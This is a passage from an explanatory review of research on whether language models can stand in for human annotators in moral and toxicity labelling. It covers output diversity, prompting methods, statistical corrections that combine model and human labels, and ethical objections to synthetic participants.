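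There is little direct evidence that this happens to moral verdicts. In the Moral Machine test, the base version did better than the instruction-tuned one in all three pairs, but only slightly for Llama, and neither version did well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured how far apart personas were in the models' internal activity. As they added education, decision style and background to personas defined by age and gender, the average distance fell by 59% in the instruction-tuned Qwen 72B and by 35% in the base version. They conclude that such training amplifies collapse. But the instruction-tuned model started with personas further apart (14.4 against 9.1) and finished at almost the same distance (5.9 against 6.0), so its steeper fall mostly reflects the wider start.

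Costa and colleagues also suspect that training after the base stage narrows the spread, because a model's developer almost entirely predicted how steady its ratings were. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered repeatedly as the same persona, its ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.01 points, compared with 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. At the low temperature they used, repeating a question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds almost nothing. But developers also differ in their base models and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, however, reports that on some datasets, some models' answers vary more than the target, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct the spread in either direction.

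### Chat templates

Chat programs wrap each request in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether this template makes the output less varied. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions both in the full template and as plain text, across nine tasks such as finishing a story or recommending a book.

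The plain version produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B finished short stories, the plain version doubled the average difference in meaning between two endings, from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or keeping just the words "user" and "assistant", restored only some of the variety. Yun and colleagues also found that the template made the model's choice of words more predictable from the start of a reply. They suggest that models learn during instruction tuning to associate the format with a particular way of answering.

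These scores don't measure the quality of the extra variety, and none of the tasks asked for a moral verdict. The result still matters for comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models, such as Occhipinti and colleagues' test of demographic profiles, because the prompt format could explain part of the difference. A researcher with a downloadable model can test this by sending the same items in both formats.

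### Temperature and cut-off rules

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but it applies the same adjustment to every item. Each probability p is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 97% on the loan story, where people split 60–40. A temperature of about 8.6 would reproduce the human split. But the same temperature would also produce a 69–31 split on a story where people are unanimous and the model is 99.9% certain.

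*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a further problem with longer answers, using 14 models. At each step, a model gives most of the probability to a few words and spreads the rest over many others, some sensible and some not. A higher temperature shifts probability to all of these less likely words, so nonsense increases along with variety. Developers often exclude words below some rank or probability, but this removes sensible words too.

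In one test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues filtered only the first two words of the output, keeping words that another model had judged sensible. The diversity score was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off rule and 0.25 with no rule. The scores varied a lot between prompts, but they suggest that a model has more good alternatives than ordinary sampling produces.

Under simplified assumptions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when nearly all the output has to make sense, each point where the text could branch cuts the effective variety to about half or less of what an even spread would give. These losses multiply, so ten such points would leave at most about a thousandth. A one-digit rating has only one such point, so this problem should affect the reasons a model gives for a verdict much more than the verdict itself.

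### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning before answering could help a model think of several sides or lead it to settle on one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared three conditions. In the first, ordinary chat models answered immediately. In the second, the prompt told them to reason step by step first. The third used DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which developers had trained to reason at length on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. The chat and reasoning models shared the same base models, in five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

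All of them received the original annotation guidelines and a reminder that annotators might disagree, then estimated what share of annotators would apply a label. The labels covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. The table shows the average error in these estimates on contested items, where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority.

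| Label | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful reply | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Step-by-step prompting helped chat models on every dataset. On contested items, reasoning models did better than chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In the table, though, they beat the chat models that answered immediately on four of the five datasets. When the prompt included five labelled examples, reasoning models did worse on four datasets than chat models that answered immediately and chat models prompted to think step by step. Results were mixed on a random sample of items, which people mostly agreed about.

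Reasoning itself therefore doesn't seem to be the cause. Ni and colleagues suspect training on single correct answers. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the guidelines and treated everyone as applying them alike, while the chat model's output took people from different backgrounds into account. Forcing longer reasoning did not reliably improve results on contested items. In Xiao and colleagues' study, turning off Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised the effective number of moral answers only from 1.83 to 2.01. Reasoning can also worsen estimates of a group's average rating.

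All these errors are large. On the contested items, a prediction of 50–50 would never be off by more than 0.17, which is smaller than every error in the table. That prediction has the advantage of knowing that the items are contested, which the models failed to detect. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of disagreement. Small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of human labels did better than the prompted models on most of the datasets. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and none of the tasks was a moral dilemma, so the comparison needs repeating with current models and moral verdicts.

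### Verbalized sampling

If a model favours one typical answer when it gives a single reply, asking for several answers with their probabilities may avoid this bias. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method, called verbalized sampling, along with their account of typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". An ordinary program then picks one joke at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

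For the loan story, a researcher could write: "Give five verdicts that readers of this story might reach. For each, add a one-sentence reason and the probability that a randomly chosen reader would give it. The probabilities must add up to 1." A model might return this.

| Verdict | Reason | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The brother never repaid the earlier loan | 0.35 |
| Acceptable | Adults don't owe their siblings money | 0.20 |
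| Acceptable | Another loan would only postpone the problem | 0.10 |
| Unacceptable | Family matters more than savings | 0.20 |
| Unacceptable | The brother could lose his home | 0.15 |

The stated share of "acceptable" is 0.65. To simulate 100 raters, the program would draw 100 rows, about 35 of which would cite the unpaid loan. If it instead sent the plain question 100 times, nearly every answer might cite the loan.

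The word "probability" can mean two things. In the joke prompt, it most naturally means how likely the model is to produce each joke. A researcher who wants synthetic labels instead needs the share of people who would give each answer, and has to ask for that share explicitly.

Verbalized sampling may not add more variety than simply asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a request for as many answers as possible, on questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the simple request and 87% with verbalized sampling. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from requesting many answers at once, as Hayati and colleagues' prompts already did.

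Those figures measure coverage and don't show whether the stated probabilities match the share of people who hold each view. The closest evidence comes from prompts that ask the model what share of people would choose each answer from a fixed set. Ni and colleagues found that stated shares beat repeated sampling in 98% of comparisons on contested items and 93% on a random sample. The comparison somewhat favored stated shares, because the prompt for repeated sampling asked for the most likely human label, which discourages minority answers. Meister and colleagues also found that stated shares did better than repeated sampling on opinion surveys. But the errors in the reasoning experiment all come from stated shares, so it is unsafe to assume that the probabilities from verbalized sampling match how people are divided. Until a researcher has checked them against human labels, the method is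 better suited to collecting reasons than to estimating how many people hold them.

### How far the analyst's choices move the result

Any of these tests might have come out differently with another model, prompt or setting. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* measures how much results vary with such choices. It simulates 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings towards racial groups. It runs the simulation in 252 versions, which combine nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of grouping the questions.

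The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people, but the correlation among the simulated people ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across versions of the simulation. When GPT-3.5 received full demographic details and answered one question at a time, the correlation was 0.24 at a temperature of 1, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Random variation between runs can't explain the whole range, because the range was just as wide among the versions with a temperature of 0.

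Some of these results look worse than they are, because a correlation estimated from 85 people is imprecise. The correlations in two random halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.24, only slightly less than the typical difference of 0.26 between a simulated sample and a human half. The small sample also makes it hard to choose a good version. The version that best matched one half of the people gave a correlation of 0.169, close to their 0.165, but for the other half it gave −0.02, while the people's correlation was 0.357.

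The same study reran a well-known demonstration that GPT-3 reproduces how Americans' political attitudes and backgrounds relate to one another. The original match with the human pattern was 0.72. Of 66 new versions, 53 gave enough usable answers, and their match ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. With 500 people, the best version for one half still worked for the other (0.88 and 0.80). Neither experiment used moral verdicts, but the lesson applies to any prompt for synthetic labels. A researcher should choose the measure of success in advance, report results for several reasonable versions, and test the chosen one on human labels not used to choose it.

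The choice of model may matter more than the persona. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 remarks by tutors. Each model labelled the remarks without a persona and as each of two education experts, using personas based on the experts' doctoral theses. Agreement (kappa) was 0.68 to 0.90 when one model used different personas, but only 0.48 to 0.64 when different models used the same persona.

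The real experts disagreed on 336 of the 825 remarks before they discussed them. GPT-4o's versions of the same two experts disagreed on only 110, about a third as many. Two specialists in one field are hard to simulate with personas, since their theses may give little indication of how they would label a tutor's remark.

He et al. therefore used models from several developers to get more varied labels. But this variety comes from differences between companies' models, which may not resemble differences between people. When Russo et al. tested models on Reddit dilemmas, pooling several barely improved on the best single model.

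## Estimating a group's average and combining model labels with human ones

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time is a poor substitute for a panel of people who disagree, but its consistency helps when a researcher wants a single number, such as the share of women who would find a comment toxic. When Amin and colleagues asked models for such numbers, one estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Researchers can also correct errors in a large set of model-generated labels by having people label a small random sample of similar items. For moral and social judgements, though, the corrected results have so far been only slightly more precise than results from the human sample alone.

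### How the error of an average breaks down

Suppose a share f* of a group would call a comment toxic, and k people or model runs each estimate f*. Each estimate is off by a shared bias μ plus a random error with variance V. The random errors of any two estimates have correlation γ, perhaps because the people follow the same media or the models learned from the same text.

The average of the k estimates is off by μ plus the average of the k random errors. The variance of that average comes from k separate errors and k(k − 1) ordered pairs of errors:

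(1/k²) × [kV + k(k − 1)γV] = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last part shrinks as k grows. Collecting more estimates cannot remove the bias or the floor that correlated errors create.

Direct labels, in which randomly chosen members of the group give their own view, have no bias, but each is either 0 or 1. If 60% of the group find the comment toxic, a label of 1 misses the true share by 0.4 and a label of 0 misses it by 0.6. The expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, and the average of k independent labels has an error of 0.24/k. By comparison, a model with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.005 has an error of 0.2² + 0.005, or 0.045. Five direct labels have an error of 0.048, so the model's estimate is about as accurate as their average. Averaging repeated answers from the model can remove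 at most the 0.005 of variance, whereas averaging 50 direct labels would reduce the total error to about 0.005.

The same model replaces fewer human labels when people agree. If 95% of the group find a comment toxic, one direct label has an expected squared error of 0.0475. A model estimate that is off by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04, so it is only about as accurate as one human label.

An estimate can also be as accurate as a few direct labels and still be poor. If the true shares range evenly from 0 to 100% across comments, a single direct label has an average squared error of 0.167. Guessing 50% for every comment, without reading any of them, has an error of 0.083, which matches the average of two labels. On the Reddit dilemmas, the panel of models that Russo and colleagues tested missed the human share by 22 points on average, which implies a squared error of at least 0.048. Even that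 poor result could be as accurate as the average of up to three labels per dilemma.

### The toxicity experiment

Amin and colleagues used an existing set of 120 online comments of varying toxicity. For each comment, at least 50 crowd workers from the group in question had rated how toxic they personally found it. The share who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the true answer. Different people had estimated what percentage of women or men would choose one of those labels. The researchers then recruited 97 non-binary people, who supplied an average of 15 direct labels and 3.5 estimates per comment. The models answered the same percentage question and received definitions of toxicity but no human labels.

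For all three groups, a single estimate from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison had a lower error than a single person's. People underestimated how many members of the group would call a comment toxic. The models were less biased, and some models overestimated the share. The models' estimates also varied far less between runs than people's did between individuals.

The finding that one model estimate matches three to five direct labels comes from the ratings by women. This comparison slightly favours the direct labels, because they came from the same raters whose average served as the true answer. Averaging several people's estimates of the group's view helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off, as the formula predicts for correlated errors. Averaging repeated answers from one model made little difference. Mixing models from different developers reduced the error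 a little, but the mixture was often less accurate than the best single model.

The choice of model could reverse the result, since some models did worse than people. Mid-sized models from one developer sometimes beat larger ones from another. These differences came mainly from bias, which also changed with the wording of the prompt. Adding definitions of toxicity and its levels generally helped the GPT-OSS models, but adding three labelled examples made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

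People estimated their own group's judgement more accurately than another group's. The extra error was larger when women estimated men's judgements than when men estimated women's. GPT-OSS-120B had a similar error for both groups.

Amin and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting the bias into an error in picturing the mix of people in a group and an error in turning that picture into a number. A man estimating women's views may know few women who are sensitive to harassment, which lowers his estimate by 0.1. He may also apply his own higher threshold for toxicity, which lowers it by another 0.1. His total error is then 0.2, and its square is 0.04, twice the 0.02 from squaring each error separately and adding the results. They suggest that a person's identity tends to push both errors in the same direction, while a model's two errors come from different stages of training and may partly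 cancel out.

The experiment measured only the total error, so it doesn't test this explanation directly. The researchers offer what they call soft evidence by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In Gemma 3 12B, instruction tuning raised the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098 and cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001. The 0.009 figure understates the base model's bias on individual comments, because overestimates on some cancel underestimates on others. The fall in variance still supports the suspicion that training after the base stage makes a model's answers more uniform.

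### Where the estimates get worse

Amin and colleagues expected models to do worse on narrower and rarer groups because the training data contain less evidence about them. When they tested this on the DICES chatbot conversations, the error of all 16 models grew as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for Black raters than for White raters, which fits the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found when models answered as Black annotators.

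Some of that increase may be noise, because a narrower group has fewer raters and a less reliable average. But narrowing the group did not always increase the error. Several models were more accurate for Gen Z men with at most a high school education than for Gen Z as a whole. The number of attributes in a description therefore does not reliably predict how accurate a model will be.

A low overall error can also hide a failure to distinguish between groups. A model that makes the same estimate for men and non-binary people on every comment may be close to both averages without showing where the two groups differ. Amin and colleagues therefore correlated the real difference between two groups on each comment with the estimated difference.

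For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 when people estimated their own group, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B with reasoning and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. The evidence that people did better than these three is modest, since the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.03 and the researchers tested 19 models. GPT-5.1 with low or moderate effort was comparable to people. For men and women, the best model reached 0.34 and people estimating their own group reached 0.27, but the difference was not significant. Neither people nor models could predict how women and non-binary people differed. These two groups may largely agree, but with only 15 non-binary raters per comment, noise could also hide real differences.

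Switching on reasoning made some estimates worse. One comment called men trash, and 89% of non-binary raters found it toxic. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated 42%. In the reasoning that Amin and colleagues inspected, models often judged the comment against the definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call it toxic. Ni and colleagues saw a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1.

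This tendency lowered the estimates for non-binary people. That brought Qwen3 8B, which had averaged 79% without reasoning, closer to the real average of 63%, but it moved Qwen3 32B, which had averaged 61%, further away.

All these results are about group averages, which don't show who disagrees or why. Amin and colleagues argue that estimating an average is easier than simulating individuals, which may explain why their results are better than those of most persona studies. They studied only toxicity and chatbot safety, and warn against extending the claim to moral or policy judgements without testing it there.

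### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Repeating a question cannot remove a model's bias, but researchers can measure that bias with a small sample of human labels. The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It requires some human annotators in every study, whereas researchers use the alternative annotator test to decide whether a model may replace them.

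Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people would answer "acceptable" across a large collection of stories. A model labels 10,000 stories, and 75% of its labels are "acceptable". People label another 200 stories, chosen at random from the same collection, and 62% of their labels are "acceptable", compared with 78% of the model's labels for those 200 stories. The human rate is 16 points lower, so subtracting 16 points from the model's 75% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

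Subtracting 3 points from the human average of 62% gives the same figure. The model accepted slightly more of the actions in the 200 stories than in the other 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more acceptable behaviour than usual. The model's labels are useful here because they show how unrepresentative the human-labelled sample is, and the model's general leniency cancels out when its two averages are compared.

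Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate as

σ_f²/N + σ_d²/n

where σ_f² is the variance of the model's labels, σ_d² is the variance of the human-minus-model difference, N is the number of items with only model labels, and n is the number with human labels as well. With thousands of model labels, the first term is tiny and the second decides the precision. If the model's labels vary as much as people's and correlate with them at ρ, then σ_d² is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the human labels. When ρ is below 0.5, this makes the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone.

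A tuned version avoids that loss by multiplying the model's labels by a weight:

λ = Cov(human, model) / [(1 + n/N)σ_f²]

If the weight in the example were 0.5, the estimate would be 62% minus 1.5 points, or 60.5%. If the model's labels were unrelated to people's, the ideal weight would be zero, leaving the human average. With the ideal weight, the n human labels are as informative as a larger number would be on their own:

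effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

The table applies this formula to 200 human and 10,000 model labels.

| Correlation between human and model labels | Effective sample size | Human labels saved, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 219 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 265 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 385 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 971 | 81% |

The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between model and human labels, so that correlation must be very high before a model can replace most of the human labels. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive the same rule for comparing two translation systems, using the correlation between the human and automatic score differences. They note that even scores that correlate negatively with human judgement can save labels, because the scores can be given a negative weight. They therefore present automatic scores as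 a way to reduce the cost of human annotation, not to replace it.

### When accurate labels still mislead

Model labels can need correction even when most of them are right. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 40% of the time.

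This can happen when a model's errors depend on the variable under study. If a model overrates offensiveness for women and underrates it for men, its overall average may be right while the gap between the groups is wrong. More of these labels make the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

The correction works even if the model is biased or has memorised some of the items, but only if the labelled items and the human raters represent the ones the researcher wants to study. A random sample of Reddit users cannot correct an estimate of what the whole population thinks. The model must also not have been trained on the human labels used for the correction. Even when these conditions hold, a single corrected estimate can still be wrong by chance, particularly if the human sample is small.

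The correction also applies to the average across a collection and leaves each synthetic label unchanged. In the example, the researcher would know that people accept about 60% of the actions, but not whether they split 60–40 on the story about the brother's loan. Several people would still have to judge that story to measure the split.

### Why the savings have been small

Disagreement between people limits how many human labels any model can save. Suppose a different person labels each story, and a model predicts the exact share of people who would accept each action. It still can't predict which side a particular rater will take. If the shares range evenly from 0 to 100%, they have a variance of 0.083, while the individual labels have a variance of 0.25. The model could therefore explain only a third of the variation and save about a third of the labels. If the shares ranged evenly from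 40 to 60%, the saving would be about 1%.

The high correlations in studies of average moral ratings therefore don't directly imply savings, because averaging many ratings per item removes most of the disagreement that makes a single label hard to predict. A researcher could collect several labels for each story to make the human averages more predictable, but the extra labels cost money.

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose treating people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as potentially informative extra observations. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions, and the combined data were no more informative than 11,275 human decisions would have been. By the formula above, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

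Survey answers gave similar results. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 human answers to correct four models' answers to questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, estimates from models prompted with demographics or personas were off by 51% to 56% on average. The tuned correction reduced the average error to about 5%.

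Most of that improvement comes from the human answers. Averaged over the three questions, the tuned correction raised the effective sample size by only 1% to 7%, depending on how the researchers had prompted or trained the models. The largest increase for any one question was 14%. At 7%, combining 100 human answers with the model's gives an estimate about as precise as 107 human answers alone. Giving the model's answers full weight lowered the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, which made the estimate from 100 human answers and the model's about as precise as one from 57 to 68 human answers alone.

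Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting its estimates. Using most of the answers for correction worked best.

The models in that study were small or are now old, so current ones may save more. Hullman and colleagues expect some limits to remain, because people can answer the same question differently on different occasions. They also think better statistical methods could extract more from the same data. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tests one such method on human preferences that correlate only weakly with a model's. The tuned correction helped only marginally, but a version that first identified the comparisons where people and the model were likely to agree was clearly more accurate.

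### Spending human labels where the model is worst

Correcting an overall average can still leave small groups with unreliable estimates, because a random sample contains few of their members. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) try to fix this with perspective-driven inference, which estimates a separate average for each group and collects more labels from groups whose ratings a model predicts poorly.

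1. A model rates all the texts, and the researchers collect an initial set of human ratings at random.
2. A second program learns to predict the model's squared error from a rater's age, gender, race and education.
3. The researchers collect more ratings in batches. The chance of requesting a rating is roughly proportional to the predicted error, with a small random component so that no rating has a zero chance. The program updates its predictions after each batch.
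4. Within each group, they apply the tuned correction and weight each human rating by 1/π, where π was its chance of selection. A rating with a one-in-four chance counts as four, which offsets the uneven sampling.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 offensiveness and 1,000 politeness ratings from POPQUORN, with a budget of 200 human ratings for each task. They repeated each test 20 times. The table shows the average error on offensiveness for GPT-5.2, in percentage points.

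| Method | Age 18–34 | Age 35–49 | Age 50 and over | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 14.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Model with a persona | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Model with ten rated examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Correction with random sampling | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction with targeted sampling | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

With either form of correction, 95% of the confidence intervals contained the real group average. Without correction, 12% did when the prompt had no persona or examples, and 53% did when it had examples.

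The benefit of targeted sampling is less clear. It collected about 26 ratings from people aged 50 and over instead of 22, but reduced the error for that group by only 0.4 points. The error for people under 35 tripled, although the number of ratings from them hardly changed. The uneven weights may be responsible, since a few heavily weighted ratings can dominate an average. On politeness, the error for the oldest group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points, while the average error rose from 6.4 to 7.1.

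Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the worst-served group and report no overall saving in human labels. With the same 200 ratings, the method had a higher average error than random sampling, so it would probably need more labels to reach the same overall accuracy. They also don't compare it with averaging the human ratings alone, which would show how much the model contributes.

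Targeted sampling can help only if the model's errors differ between groups. On three further datasets, covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech, none of 21 tests showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The researchers tried targeted sampling on the sarcasm data, which had the largest gaps. They collected 38% more ratings from Black raters and lowered the error for that group from 8.7 to 8.2 points, but the average error across ethnic groups rose. They recommend using the initial random sample to check for group differences before choosing targeted sampling.

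Including a few human ratings in the prompt often worked better than using a persona. When rating offensiveness, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average error of 28.9 points with a plain prompt, 48.4 with personas and 5.3 with ten rated examples. Examples were the best or joint best choice for seven of the eight models on each task. But they made GPT-5.1 worse in the toxicity experiment, so a researcher should use separate human labels to test whether examples help.

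### Accuracy and having a say

Some critics object to replacing people even if the model's estimates are accurate. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed 16 papers and commercial products that propose or test using models in place of human participants. Fourteen mentioned speed, and eight mentioned making data more diverse. The researchers argue that diversifying data this way conflicts with the reasons for including people.

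Agnew and colleagues distinguish representation (responding to people's interests and views) from inclusion (giving people some power over the work). A human rater can withhold data, leave the study, complain about the question or report unethical research. When a model estimates what non-binary people find toxic, they have none of these options, and the developer decides whether the estimate is good enough. Agnew and colleagues see an irony in simulating marginalised communities to make up for their exclusion, since those communities remain excluded.

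They also argue that replacing people with models weakens a study's conclusions. Suppose people compare two website designs on a seven-point scale, where a 2 means preferring the first design. A researcher interprets a 2 partly by imagining being in the rater's position. If an alien gave a 2, the researcher would have no good reason to conclude that it preferred the first design. Models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human writing, but the researchers think people can still understand a model this way only to a very limited extent.

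Better models could overcome some practical problems, such as false statements and outdated attitudes. But Agnew and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone would not make replacing people compatible with representation, inclusion and understanding. Even if the estimates had no error, the people they described would still have no way to object to how a company used them.

This argument is strongest when the labels affect the people they describe. If a platform uses estimates of what Black users find offensive to decide which posts to remove, those users have a claim to be consulted. The argument is weaker for a study of how strangers judge a quarrel over a loan. Many paid raters have little influence to lose, since they label comments for a few cents each and never learn what the labels are for. Agnew and colleagues criticise such shallow participation, so their objection applies to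 much ordinary annotation as well as to synthetic labels.

Amin and colleagues accept that the most accurate method may not be the most legitimate one. They write that in high-stakes settings, direct judgement by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy. They recommend using models to estimate averages, with regular human checks, and saving human effort for questions that need context or participation. They also warn that a model can be consistently wrong about a group, and that its mistaken picture could become the standard one.

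*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) similarly argues that models can complement human participants as simulations but cannot replace them. The correction methods fit this view, because a change in people's opinions would show up in the next human sample. But with these methods people have influence only through their labels, and the researcher still chooses the question, the groups and how the result is used.

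Targeted sampling also places a new burden on the groups whose views models predict worst, because their members would do more of the labelling. Mehrotra and colleagues note that these groups are often already marginalised. They say researchers should tell these raters about the arrangement and pay them accordingly.

Agnew and colleagues don't reject every use of simulated participants. They want the people concerned to help set a project's goals, check whether the model represents their views, and have a way to object and seek redress. Some communities may prefer to leave the work to a model, but the researchers argue that a project's team should ask them first.
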